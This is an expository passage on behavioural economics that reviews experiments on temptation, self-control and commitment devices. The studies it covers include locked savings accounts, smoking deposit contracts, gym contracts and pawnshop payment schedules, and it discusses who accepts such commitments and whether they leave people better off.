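Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, set up an experiment to observe the effort of resisting temptation. In a laboratory at New York University, 120 people each wrote down an incredible or strange thing that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter read it in front of everyone, acting surprised. The subjects then learned that they would spend up to an hour watching a four-digit number that changed every second. The computer would ask them five times, without warning, for the last number they had seen, and they would earn $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

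Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, the story for certain, and a free choice during the task. To encourage honest answers, Toussaert made subjects more likely to get the menus they ranked higher. But half the time she gave them the free choice regardless of their ranking, so she could see whether people who had preferred no access would read the story.

Of the 120 subjects, 54 ranked having no access strictly first. Among these, 43 put the free choice second and the certain story last, which is the self-control ranking. They made up 36% of all subjects, compared with the 8% that random answers would have produced. Only 2.5% gave the ranking of someone who is certain they will give in, as a sophisticated person with a known present bias would be. Another 7% ranked the certain story above the free choice, perhaps because they expected to feel guilty about reading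 it when they could have refrained.

Of the 43 subjects with the self-control ranking, 27 ended up with the free choice, and one of them read the story. Among the other 60 subjects who had the choice, 15 read it. Toussaert had also paid subjects for correctly predicting what someone with their own ranking would do, and only one of the 43 predicted that such a person would read the story. The 43 were not paying to avoid a small risk of giving in, since those unsure of resisting offered about as much to remove the option as those who were sure (13 cents against 15). Those curious about the story offered more than those who weren't curious (20 cents against 7).

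Resisting the story seems to have taken effort. About 52% of the subjects without access to it answered all five prompts correctly, against 32% of those who were free to read it. Toussaert did not assign the menus purely at random, because subjects' rankings affected their odds of getting each menu. After she adjusted for this, the gap was similar in size but only marginally significant. The most natural reading is that subjects had trouble keeping their minds off the story, which was uncomfortable and also reduced their earnings.

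The experiment supports the idea that some people want to avoid temptations they would resist, but they would pay only small amounts to do so. Toussaert let subjects pay up to 50 cents, or do up to ten more minutes of the task, to swap a menu for one they had ranked higher. The 43 subjects with the self-control ranking offered 14 cents on average to remove the choice, and 18 of them offered nothing. Counting only people who would pay for what they said they preferred, the share with that ranking falls to 23%.

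The 2.5% figure is also a poor guide to how common present bias is. The experiment took place within two hours, in a room with no other distractions, so subjects had little chance to misjudge themselves. The gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study had four weeks to do so, and they went less often than they had forecast. Toussaert suggests that models of costly self-control suit stable, familiar settings with little delay, and that models of present bias with partial naivete suit unpredictable ones.

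Her data also suggest that set betweenness does not hold for everyone. A third of her subjects ranked the free choice strictly first, which the rule forbids. Together with the apparently guilty subjects, they make up about 41% of the sample. Measured by what people would pay, the combined share is 25%. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an experiment on privacy choices in which participants likewise valued flexibility more than committing in advance.

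### What a ranking of menus says about welfare

Choices between menus can reveal harms that ordinary consumption data miss. Toussaert's example is a ban on smoking in public places. An economist who estimates its benefits by counting failed attempts to quit and multiplying by the cost of each will find a gain only for people who still smoke. A former smoker who stays off cigarettes with effort would also gain from not having to smell them, but the count would miss this gain. Her willingness to pay for the ban would reflect it, as long as she understands her own difficulties and can afford to pay.

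That condition matters because Gul and Pesendorfer assume that people correctly foresee what they will choose. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe someone who prefers a menu with a burger and a salad to one with only the burger, but then eats the burger every time. They interpret this as self-deception. In the morning, she ranks the menus the same way as someone who goes on to resist the burger. In Toussaert's experiment, nearly half of the subjects who read the story had expected not to read it.

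Gul and Pesendorfer claim a further advantage over Strotz's approach. If a person's preferences change between morning and noon, removing the burger fails the multi-self Pareto test because the noon self objects. In their model, her preferences stay the same all day, so she is unambiguously better off without a temptation she ranked below the alternative in the morning. This seems to settle which self should count.

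The answer depends, however, on what u means. In the last row of the table, where she eats the burger, the formula adds 4 for the burger and 8 for satisfying the craving, then subtracts 8 for the craving itself, so giving in to it brings her no net pleasure. Someone who thinks a burger is better when eaten with appetite will find the total of 4 too low. The morning ranking can't refute this view, because it reflects only what she thought of the lunch before she was hungry. Dekel and colleagues read the commitment ranking as the person's view of what she ought to do, but they add that this reading is not a formal part of their model, and they refer readers to a critique of it by the economist Jawwad Noor.

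The mistaken planner, who expects a treat to be worth 6 when it is really worth 9, is a hard case for the same reason. She prefers a menu without the treat, expects to eat the treat if it is there, and values the mixed menu no more than the treat alone. Gul and Pesendorfer would say she has an overwhelming temptation and would count removing the treat as a gain, although it leaves her worse off.

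## Who accepts an offer to be bound, and what it does for them

Toussaert's subjects would pay only a few cents to keep a tempting story out of reach. Cigarettes, alcohol and money set aside for school fees tempt people for longer and with worse consequences, so they should give people a stronger reason to bind themselves. Economists have tested this by offering real commitment devices to bank clients, smokers and workers and recording the take-up, the share who accept. In the best experiments, they also chose at random who would get the offer, then compared everyone who got it, including those who refused, with people who weren't offered it. Comparing those who accepted with those who refused would be misleading, because someone who opens a locked account may have been about to save more anyway.

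### Savings behind a lock

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* describes a savings account that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on Mindanao in the Philippines. Each client chose either a date or a target sum, and the bank kept the money until then, except in emergencies such as a hospital stay. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one and differed only in restricting withdrawals.

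The bank's marketers visited 710 clients at home or at work, and 202 (28%) opened the account. Most chose a date, usually before a celebration such as Christmas or a village fiesta. A large majority also paid a small fee for a money box to which only the bank had the key, though anyone could have broken it open. In an earlier survey, the researchers had asked clients to choose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones. Women who were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account, as theory predicts for people who know they are present-biased. The pattern for men was similar but not statistically significant.

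After a year, the savings of clients assigned to the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group's, or about 80% of their starting balance. The estimate is imprecise. Marketers had also visited a third group to urge them to save more in their ordinary accounts, and the offer group's average gain over this group was small enough to be chance. The locked account looks more favourable on a measure that gives less weight to a few large savers. Clients assigned to the offer were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to have increased their savings at all, and nearly 6 points more likely than the group that got only the sales visit.

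So the lock probably had an effect, but not for everyone who chose it. Half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The figures also cover only savings at that bank, so money moved there from a jar at home would count as a gain. When 110 of the accounts with a date matured, all but one of the clients left the money where it was, and some gave up a higher interest rate by doing so. They may have valued the lock, or they may not have got round to moving the money.

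### Smokers who staked their own money

A contract to stop smoking has a clearer purpose than a locked account, which people may use to keep money from relatives. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, worked with the same bank, whose marketers approached people in the street and asked whether they smoked regularly. They signed up 2,000 smokers, gave all of them a leaflet on quitting, and offered a contract to 781 of them, chosen at random.

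A smoker who signed paid at least 50 pesos (about $1) into an account that earned no interest. He could add money but not withdraw it. Six months later he was due to take a urine test for nicotine and its by-products. He got everything back if he passed, and the bank gave the money to charity if he failed or didn't turn up.

Nearly three quarters of the smokers who got the offer said they wanted to stop at some point, but only 18% wanted to stop now, and 83 (11%) signed. Of those who signed, 74% expected to have quit within six months, against 48% of those who refused. Signers were also more likely to say they already avoided places that made them want to smoke, which suggests some foresight. Convenience also mattered, as take-up was 12% when the bank sent someone to collect deposits every week and 4% when clients had to go to a branch.

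By the end, the average signer had staked about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Of the signers, 66% failed and lost their money. They had made about 7 deposits, compared with 21 for those who succeeded, so it seems that many stopped depositing once they saw they were likely to fail.

A year after the offer, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find, with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how one counts the missing people. About 9% to 15% of the control group had quit, so the offer raised the rate by over a third. A third group received wallet cards with pictures of diseased lungs and bad teeth, but the cards had little detectable effect.

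The smokers who signed the contract can't account for the whole difference between the offer group and the control group. In the largest wave of the trial, counting everyone who missed the later test as a smoker, 11.5% of those offered the contract passed, against 8.5% of the control group. Of the 515 smokers offered it in that wave, 49 had signed, and nine of those passed, which is less than 2% of the 515. Even if none of the nine would have quit without the contract, more than a third of the 3-point gap came from smokers who turned it down. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible, but a gap of that size could also be partly chance.

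### Workers, drinkers and dairy farmers

Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, ran a year-long experiment with data-entry workers in India who were paid a fixed rate per unit of work. Workers could choose a daily target. They earned the usual rate if they reached it and half that rate if they fell short, so a target could never earn them extra money. They still chose targets 36% of the time, and having the choice raised output by about 2%. Output tended to rise as payday approached, a sign of present bias, and the workers with the sharpest rise were more likely to want targets.

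Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, studied cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. He paid some of them for passing a breathalyser test when they came to his office each day. These payments cut daytime drinking, and the drivers who got them saved more. He also let drivers choose between money that depended on being sober and money they would get regardless. Between 31% and 55% chose the sobriety condition, depending on the terms, according to Carrera and colleagues' table of results from dozens of such studies. About a third chose it even when the unconditional payment was higher than the most they could earn by staying sober.

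Casaburi and Macchiavello (2019) offered dairy farmers in Kenya a choice between daily and monthly payment for the milk they sold every day. Monthly payment can help a farmer make a large purchase, because small daily payments are easy to spend as they arrive. *Demand and Supply of Infrequent Payments as a Commitment Device* reports that most farmers chose monthly payment even when the buyer offered a higher price for daily payment.

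In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) count all three studies among those with robust demand for commitment. In their own study, by contrast, 11% of borrowers chose a loan with fixed instalments. One possible reason is that data entry, drinking and selling milk happen every day, so people have had many chances to see how they actually behave, whereas a smoker may seriously try to quit only every few years.

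### Limits on games and phones

In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2018) gave players of an online game the option of limiting their own play. About 25% used it, and they had previously played longer and more often than those who didn't. Half of those who used it set limits at least 60% of the times they could.

Offering the limits shortened sessions by 2.8% and made them 6.1% less frequent, but players stayed with the game for 5.5% more weeks. Together, these figures imply that total playing time fell by only about 4%. Acland and Chow think the limits made the game more rewarding, so people kept playing. That would suit a player who wanted to play a little every evening, but it might not suit one who wanted to quit.

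Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and gave some of them an app for setting daily time limits on other apps. Those given the app reduced their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to set limits and they could loosen the limits for the following day. From these and other results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Most phones now include similar limits.

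### How many accept

Carrera and colleagues found 33 studies of take-up, of which 14 attach a penalty to failure. Take-up in those 14 ranges from 11%, for the Philippine smokers, to 73%, for a class of business students who could set binding deadlines for their papers. The average is 37% across the 14 studies, 22% in the five where people risked their own money, and 47% in the six where they risked money the researchers had given them. Other authors sometimes give the 22% as the average for all 14.

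People may feel freer to gamble with money they didn't have yesterday, although in theory the source of the money should make no difference. Someone who gives up a certain $80 for a conditional $80 stands to lose as much as someone who stakes $80 of her own. In *Healthier by Precommitment*, Schwartz, Mochon, Wyper and colleagues (2014) tested an offer between these two cases. Households that already got 25% off healthy groceries could pledge to raise the healthy share of their shopping by 5 percentage points, and lose the discount in any month they missed that target. The 36% who agreed raised the share by an average of 3.5 points, less than they had pledged.

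| Offer | What a person gives up by accepting | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | access to the money until a chosen goal | 28% |
| Limits on an online game (Acland and Chow) | some freedom to play | about 25% |
| Deposit against smoking (Giné and colleagues) | own deposit, if the test is failed | 11% |
| Output targets (Kaur and colleagues) | half the pay rate, if the target is missed | 36% |
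| Grocery pledge (Schwartz and colleagues) | a month's discount, if the target is missed | 36% |
| Pay for sobriety (Schilbach) | a certain payment | 31–55% |

The first two offers in the table carry no penalty, but they were no more popular than most of the others. In the studies that Carrera and colleagues list under removing options, take-up was 6% for one savings offer in Malawi, 4% to 9% in an experiment with savings and credit contracts, and as high as 50% in an experiment on food. An offer without a fee or a fine can still leave a person worse off if she urgently needs the money she locked away.

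Charging for a commitment device reduces demand for it. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, cites an experiment with tedious tasks in which commitment was popular when it was free but not when it had any price. He says people rarely pay much to restrict their choices, and names Schilbach's drivers as an exception.

### Why most people say no

Few people ask for protection from present bias, which is puzzling if it is as common as economists think. Laibson answers that commitment is often a bad deal, even for someone who knows she is present-biased. He imagines that she has a chore that takes an hour, such as joining a retirement savings plan. The hour costs her $20 on average, and each day of delay costs her $5. She counts everything after today at 0.7 of its value (β = 0.7, δ = 1). The day before she can start, she may sign a free contract that obliges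 her to do the chore the next day.

Suppose first that the hour costs exactly $20 every day. Each day she compares $20 now with $25 tomorrow (the $20 plus the $5 loss), which she counts as 0.7 × $25 = $17.50, so she is inclined to wait, and will be again tomorrow. In Laibson's model, signing the contract would save her about $3.60.

Now suppose the cost depends on how busy she is, and is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. Without the contract, she will do the chore on the first day that it costs less than about $14.70. That takes a few days, and the chore and the waiting together cost her about $16 on average. With the contract, she has to do it tomorrow however busy she is, at an average cost of $20. She is right to refuse, because the contract would cure her procrastination but also stop her from waiting for a quiet day, which is worth more. A person with no present bias would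 do the chore on the first day it cost less than $20, for an average total of $15, so her bias costs her only about $1.

She would want the contract if delay were more expensive. At $15 a day, waiting for a good day costs her about $21.30, so a contract that costs her $20 on average is worth $1.30. But real contracts also have a price, even if it is only the trouble of setting them up and finding someone to enforce them, which Laibson crudely guesses at $5. With costs spread between $0 and $40, the contract would be worth less than $2 to her whatever the daily loss.

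Naivete reduces demand further. If her β is really 0.7 but she believes it is 0.85, she underestimates how much she will put off the chore. In the $15 case, she would value the contract at about 4 cents.

These calculations concern a single chore with modest stakes, and Laibson says the benefits of commitment will differ in other settings. A man who drinks away part of his wages every day loses much more to temptation than someone who joins a savings plan a few days late, and he gains little from being able to choose when to act. That fits the unusual demand for commitment among the rickshaw drivers. Carrera and colleagues also point out that results from the Indian data-entry workers agree with the prediction that people want commitment less when they are less certain about the day ahead.

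Uncertainty especially hurts contracts with a penalty, because a signer who fails on a bad day also loses the stake. Someone who stakes $80 and has a one-in-five chance of failing expects to lose $16. The stronger she thinks her present bias is, the more likely she thinks she is to lose the stake, so the people who feel they most need help may find the contract least attractive. Carrera and colleagues work out a simple case in which nobody who believes their β is 0.8 or more wants any commitment if, on at least one day in five, the effort isn't worth making.

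People already use everyday devices against temptation, such as those Bryan and colleagues list, so low take-up of formal contracts doesn't mean that they do nothing about it. In a 2018 lecture, Laibson gave website blockers and deleting a distracting app as further examples. Someone who already keeps no cigarettes at home may have less use for a bank's deposit scheme. Experiments that count only acceptances of a new device miss the devices people already use.

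### What an acceptance means

By the same calculations, fewer people should accept than do. Carrera and colleagues suggest that many acceptances are errors. If only 5% of people really want a contract and one choice in ten is a mistake, 14% will sign, because mistaken acceptances outnumber mistaken refusals. Others may sign because they find it hard to refuse a friendly researcher, or because they assume that a bank wouldn't offer something useless. At the gym that Carrera and colleagues studied, around 30% of members accepted contracts that penalised them for going too often, which is hard to explain as self-control.

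People may also commit themselves to the tempting option. Favara and Sanchez (2026), in *When choice matters*, studied participants in Peru from Young Lives, which follows the same people over many years. The participants would need a snack after a blood test. The day before, they could either commit to a healthy or an unhealthy snack or choose at the time, and 68.5% preferred to commit. Some participants, chosen at random, were told the purpose of committing, but this made no significant difference.

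The researchers then overrode some participants' snack commitments, again at random, and made them choose on the spot. *When choice matters* reports that people who had committed to the healthy snack then chose it less often, as one would expect if the commitment was protecting them. But people who had committed to the unhealthy snack became more likely to eat the healthy one, so for them a binding choice led to a worse diet.

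The experiment gives good reason not to treat high take-up as a measure of people's wish to resist temptation, but it is weaker evidence that temptation made them change snacks. People who had picked the healthy snack could only switch to the unhealthy one, and vice versa, so random changes of mind would produce the same pattern. Some people may also have planned to reward themselves after a needle, or wanted to get the decision out of the way.

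In *Precommitment promotes healthier food choices under stress*, Forbes, Raio and Kalenscher (2026) found behaviour closer to the textbook account. They tested 29 people who generally tried to eat healthily, once under stress and once without it. The more stressed people felt, the more they chose food that was tastier but less healthy. When more stressed, they also committed themselves in advance more often, which offset the effect. With so few participants, this shows only that some people can recognise when they are vulnerable and act on it.

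The best evidence that some people really want to be bound comes from those who gave up money for it, such as the rickshaw drivers and the Kenyan farmers, and from studies in which more impatient people were keener to commit. The link with impatience isn't consistent, though. Besides the Philippines study, Carrera and colleagues cite two others that found it and two in which people with worse self-control problems were less likely to commit.

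None of this shows that being bound made them better off. The offer of the smokers' contract seems to have helped people quit, yet two thirds of those who signed lost their deposits. In another Philippine trial, which Anett Hofmann described on a World Bank blog, 55% of people who signed up for a savings plan with fixed instalments defaulted and paid a penalty. Some of the smokers who failed told the bank that they had at least spent less on cigarettes, which may have made up for part of the loss. To judge whether the smokers' contract was worth offering, we would have to weigh the health gains of the third who passed against the lost money and disappointment of the rest, and allow for those who would have quit anyway.

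## Commitments that leave their buyers worse off

Two thirds of the smokers who signed the Philippine contract lost their deposits. Bad luck may explain some of these failures, but a smoker who underestimates her cravings may also stake too little to overcome them, so that she keeps smoking and loses her deposit too.

### A penalty that is too small

In the treat example, with a pleasure of 6, a harm of 8 and a β of 0.5, eating the treat is worth 2 to a person on Tuesday. Suppose that on Monday she can sign a contract that makes her pay a penalty as soon as she eats the treat. Any penalty above 2 will stop her from eating it.

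She believes, however, that her β will be 0.6, so she predicts that the treat will be worth 6 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2 to her and sets a penalty of 1.25. On Tuesday, eating it is still worth 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, so she eats it and pays the penalty. By the long-run criterion, she ends up with 6 − 8 − 1.25 = −3.25. Without the contract, she would have eaten the treat and ended up with −2.

She could have named a penalty of 100 and lost nothing as long as she never had to pay it. But if she might have a good reason to eat the treat, such as a host who would be offended if she refused, she wants the smallest penalty that will work. In the table, everyone who signs is assumed to reason this way and name a penalty 0.05 above the value she predicts. The true β is 0.5 in every row.

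| Believed value β̂ | Predicted value of the treat on Tuesday | Penalty she names | What she does | Result by the long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | −2 | none | eats it | −2 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.45 | eats it and pays | −2.45 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.25 | eats it and pays | −3.25 |
| 0.51 | 1.92 | 1.97 | eats it and pays | −3.97 |
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 2 | 2.05 | resists | 0 |

The naive person does better than anyone who is partly right about herself, because she sees no need for a contract. The person who is almost exactly right does worst, but this result is fragile, because she would have resisted with a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.05. The person at 0.6 would need a margin of more than 0.8, and she has no reason to think she needs one that large.

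*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) models this problem for contracts that penalize people who don't save. Illness or a lost job may stop someone from saving, and she then owes the penalty through no fault of her own. Someone who expects to be strongly tempted needs a large penalty and could lose a lot, so she may sensibly refuse to sign. Someone who expects to be only mildly tempted thinks a small penalty will be enough, and she signs. Among people who know they can't save without help, those who underestimate their present bias are therefore the most likely to sign up and the most likely to fail.

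### Savers who set their own fines

John, who previously published as Hofmann, tested this in the Philippine savings trial with the 55% default rate. Her team surveyed 913 people in low-income areas near two branches of a rural bank on Mindanao, nearly all of them women who managed a household budget. A marketer then encouraged each person to plan for a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs. The plan set a goal, a date three to six months away and regular instalments.

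The bank offered a randomly chosen half of the sample an account that made the plan binding. If a client fell three instalments behind, the bank closed her account and gave a penalty to charity. She set the penalty when she signed, but it had to be at least 150 pesos, or 250 if her goal was above 2,500 pesos. These minimums were roughly a day's wage. The bank offered a quarter of the sample the kind of locked account that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin had studied, and the remaining quarter no commitment.

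Of the 423 people who heard the instalment offer, 114 (27%) accepted. By their goal dates, people in this half of the sample had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, after any penalties. The locked account raised savings by only 148 pesos, so a bank that looked only at averages would conclude that the instalment product was much better.

But the average came from 51 clients who completed their plans. The other 63 defaulted, and 35 of them made no deposit after the first. Thirty-one clients lost everything they had paid in.

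Bad luck does not explain the defaults well, because emergencies would have spread them over the months of the plan. John asked people about illnesses, lost jobs and other emergencies, and estimated that a household had one in about 3% of weeks. Yet 31% of clients stopped right after the opening deposit. Defaulters also did not overestimate their income any more than successful savers did. However, 80% of clients had chosen a weak commitment, with the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

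John also tried to measure how well people knew themselves. She measured present bias with choices between earlier and later payments, as Ashraf, Karlan and Yin had. Then she asked people to imagine winning ten free restaurant dinners to use over two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. The difference is a rough measure of how tempted people think they are.

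Among people whose choices about money showed present bias, those who reported little temptation were more likely to open the account and then default. Those who reported a lot of temptation tended not to open one, and the few who did chose larger penalties. The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern can't account for most of the defaults, because only 22% of defaulters showed present bias on John's test, against 17% of the whole sample. The test probably misses many present-biased people. Over a third of the sample always took the earlier payment, which shows that they were impatient but not whether they were more impatient when the reward was immediate.

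Family conflict is another likely cause. Clients with less say in household decisions defaulted more often, perhaps because they discovered that saving every week caused arguments at home. They too had signed a contract that didn't suit them, but a larger penalty would only have cost them more.

After the goal dates had passed, John offered clients the account again. Of those who had defaulted, 71% declined, which suggests that many had come to see the first contract as a mistake. Of the successful savers, 35% also declined, although some of them may have had nothing left to save for.

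Whether the bank should have offered the account depends on how one adds up gains and losses. The defaulters paid a total of 11,370 pesos in penalties. The successful savers could have refunded this for 223 pesos each, about 8% of the average sum they were saving for, and many would still have come out ahead. But nobody asked them to, so the defaulters, who had misjudged themselves, bore the loss.

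A higher minimum penalty might have helped. In the treat example, a minimum of 2.5 would stop anyone who signed from eating the treat, and would deter some people who should not sign. A minimum of 1.5 would be worse than none for the person at 0.6, because she would still sign and eat the treat, and would lose 3.5 instead of 3.25. The 150-peso minimum in the Philippines may have had the same problem.

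### Signing up to go more and to go less

John's clients seem to have wanted roughly the right thing but bought too little of it. Others may accept a commitment without a clear idea of what they want from it. Carrera and colleagues found evidence of this in a gym experiment.

Besides the payments per visit, Carrera and colleagues offered members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the only good reason to choose it is to change one's own behaviour. Even so, 49% chose it. The share was 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

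Around 30% of members accepted the contracts to go less, which paid the $80 only if they came fewer times than the target. Carrera and colleagues found that about half of those who signed up to go more also signed up to go less, though no one can want both at the same threshold. Members who accepted one kind of contract were more likely to accept the other, as one would expect if many acceptances are errors.

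Members understood the difference between the two questions, since those who expected to come often thought they were likely to make at least 12 visits and unlikely to make fewer. The problem remains even without the people who signed up both to go more and to go less. Judged by what they would pay for incentives, members who signed up only to go more had no stronger wish to change their behaviour than other members did.

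The reminder and warning that made some members more realistic about themselves reduced by 8 percentage points the share who signed up to go more. On average, members forecast 11.5 visits without an incentive but made only 7.2. A target of 12 looks safe to someone who believes the forecast, but not to someone who realises that 7 visits are more likely.

In the last round of the experiment, the researchers gave some members the 12-visit contract at random, whether or not they had wanted it. Attendance rose by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted the contract and by 4.0 among those who hadn't, so wanting it was no sign that a member would respond to it more. Among those who had wanted it, 35% missed the target.

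Carrera and colleagues used their model of present bias to compare the extra exercise with the lost money, judging outcomes by the long-run criterion. They valued the health benefit of a visit at $9.66, which they estimated from members' own choices. On average, people who accepted a contract were worse off by the equivalent of $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract.

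Part of the loss was money forfeited by those who fell short. The contract also encouraged people to put off their visits until the last days, when they had to go even if it was inconvenient. Somebody else can use the forfeited money, and once Carrera and colleagues count it, they find a modest gain for society as a whole. But they estimate that paying every member $1.90 per visit would have raised attendance as much as the contract did and produced a larger gain.

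These figures depend on the model's assumptions, such as that how unpleasant a visit is one day is unrelated to how unpleasant it is the next. The model did predict fairly well how the 12-visit contract would change attendance, although the researchers had not used that information to build it. The losses also reflect a harsh design, in which a member who came 11 times lost as much as one who never came. Contracts with a small penalty for each missed visit might do better.

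### Paying for protection one didn't need

Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger studied a home grocery delivery programme in which customers could commit, at no charge, not to exchange the food they had ordered. Demand for this commitment was higher among customers who were less likely to exchange healthy items for unhealthy ones, as Ek and Samahita (2022) note in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*. If people judged their own temptations well, those with the worst self-control would instead be the keenest to commit.

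By contrast, people with more present bias were more interested in commitment at the Philippine bank in Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's study and at the Indian data-entry firm. John's model allows for both patterns because it predicts that demand comes mostly from people who see a moderate self-control problem in themselves. Whether demand rises or falls with self-control therefore depends on who is in the sample and what is on offer.

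Since commitment was free in the grocery programme, customers who didn't need it lost little by asking for it. Ek and Samahita wanted to know whether people would also pay for protection they didn't need. They recruited Americans online to copy rows of blurry Greek letters for 15 minutes and paid them 50 cents for each row they copied accurately enough. After one round, subjects learned that YouTube videos from categories they had picked would pop up during the next one. They could bid up to a dollar to have the videos removed.

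A higher bid raised the chance of removal, but never above one half, so Ek and Samahita could see how people who wanted the videos removed coped with them. About 40% of subjects bid something, but 94% of all subjects worked with the videos anyway, and most of them ignored the videos.

Ek and Samahita then compared each bid with the earnings the subject had actually lost to the videos. By this measure, 19% had bid too much and 48% too little. When they also accounted for how hard subjects had found it to ignore the videos, the shares were 17% and 24%. Compared with other subjects, those who bid too much had expected the videos to slow them down more, but the videos had slowed them down less.

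Not all of these bids were mistakes, because paying to avoid a temptation is partly insurance. Someone who thinks she has a one in five chance of losing $2 to the videos can reasonably bid 40 cents, even though four times out of five the money will seem wasted. Across the whole sample, people lost nearly five times as much by bidding too little as by bidding too much. This comparison counts only money, and the stakes were small, but it suggests that people who turn down a commitment may lose more than people who buy one they don't need.

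### Fixed payments for people who would refuse them

It is hard to measure what people lose by refusing a commitment, because those who refuse a contract normally never get it. DiTraglia and colleagues solved this problem in a 2012 experiment at six pawnshops in Mexico City, which they reported in 2026.

A borrower at one of these shops hands over gold jewellery and receives 70% of its value in cash, at 7% interest a month. She has about three months to repay and can pay any amount at any time. If she doesn't repay in full or renew the loan, the shop keeps both the jewellery and anything she has already paid. Borrowers put their chance of recovering the jewellery at 92% on average, but 44% of the loans on these terms ended in default.

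The researchers designed a second contract that differed only in requiring three equal monthly payments. Late payments carried a fee of 2% of the sum due, which the shop could collect only from borrowers who came back for their jewellery. Each day, a computer randomly assigned each shop to offer only the flexible contract, only the fixed payments, or a choice between them. Borrowers answered a survey before they learned which contracts were on offer, and about 96% of those surveyed took a loan on each kind of day.

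A borrower's cost is her interest and fees, plus what she loses if the shop keeps her jewellery. The averages below cover 6,304 loans.

| What the shop offered that day | Who had fixed payments | Average cost in pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible contract only | nobody | 942 |
| A choice | the 11% who asked for them | 930 |
| Fixed payments only | everybody | 759 |

Imposing fixed payments cut borrowers' costs by an average of 183 pesos, or 19% (first and last rows). The default rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. Borrowers paid about 32 pesos more in fees, but they saved more than that on interest because they repaid sooner, and they lost less jewellery.

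The last two rows show the effect on people who would have refused fixed payments. Since the computer picked the days at random, about 11% of borrowers on any day would choose fixed payments if they could. They had fixed payments on both kinds of day, so the whole difference of 171 pesos must come from the other 89%, who had a flexible contract on the days with a choice and fixed payments on the days without one. Dividing 171 by 0.89 gives an average saving of about 192 pesos for each of them.

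The same method gives the effect on the 11% who would have chosen fixed payments. The average cost was 12 pesos lower on days with a choice than on days with only the flexible contract, and this saving must have come from that 11%. DiTraglia and colleagues estimate it at 112 pesos each, but the group is so small that the margin of error is more than 1,000 pesos either way. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who asked for fixed payments gained more than the rest would have, but it does show that many of those who refused gave up a substantial saving.

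This reasoning assumes that a contract has the same effect whether a person chooses it or has it imposed on her. That would be doubtful for drug treatment, where an unwilling patient may respond differently from a volunteer, but it is more plausible for a payment schedule. The comparison between days with only flexible contracts and days with only fixed payments doesn't need this assumption.

Many borrowers could have lost money even though borrowers saved on average. Without further assumptions, the data show only that at least 28% of all borrowers had lower costs with fixed payments. DiTraglia and colleagues also used the survey to look for groups whose costs would rise. Only about 1% of those who would refuse fixed payments belonged to groups with a predicted increase. Some people in the other groups may still have lost money, for reasons the survey didn't cover.

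### Why such a small fee worked

In the survey, 72% of borrowers said they were completely certain they would recover their jewellery, but 42% of these people defaulted when they had the flexible contract. Someone who is sure of repaying sees no use for a payment schedule. Among people who would refuse fixed payments, having to make them saved those who had been certain 216 pesos on average, and the others 46. The difference could be chance (p = 0.12), but it suggests that the fixed payments corrected for some people's mistaken confidence.

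Borrowers who were certain they would come back for their jewellery also had more reason to respond to the late fee, because they expected to pay any they ran up. A borrower with doubts could reason that she might never have to pay the fee and would lose any early payments if she defaulted. Asking borrowers to promise monthly payments without a late fee had almost no effect.

Two differences may help explain why a 2% fee changed behaviour in Mexico while a penalty of a day's wage failed for most savers in the Philippines. The pawnshop borrowers stood to lose their jewellery whatever they signed, and the fee mainly prompted them to act sooner, whereas the savers had nothing at stake except the penalty. Failing also had milder consequences for the borrowers, who owed slightly more if they missed a payment, than for the savers, who lost their accounts if they fell behind. DiTraglia and colleagues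 kept the fee small partly because a large one could have hurt borrowers who only partly kept up.

### Lower costs and welfare

DiTraglia and colleagues warn that the 19% saving in money doesn't prove borrowers were better off, because the schedule affects borrowers differently. Those who would have paid early anyway are unaffected. Those who never pay early gain nothing and have to pay extra fees if they recover their jewellery. The rest pay early only because of the schedule. They gain if they had overestimated their chances of repaying or underestimated how much paying early would help. If they had judged both correctly, the schedule pushes them away from their best choice.

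Paying early also takes cash from people who have little, and 89% of borrowers said they were pawning because of an emergency. If they had to borrow at 7% a month to make the early payments, the average saving would fall from 183 pesos to 107. A family that needs the money for medicine may value having it now at much more than 7% a month. But the researchers calculate that borrowers would have to discount the future at more than 1,000% a year for the flexible contract to be worth its extra cost, which they consider implausible. They did not measure the stress of meeting a monthly deadline.

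Borrowers who had been given fixed payments were no more likely to choose them later, which weakens the idea that borrowers had refused them only because the contract was unfamiliar. Those given fixed payments were more likely to take out another loan from the same shop (39% against 32%), but perhaps only because more of them had got their jewellery back and could pawn it again.

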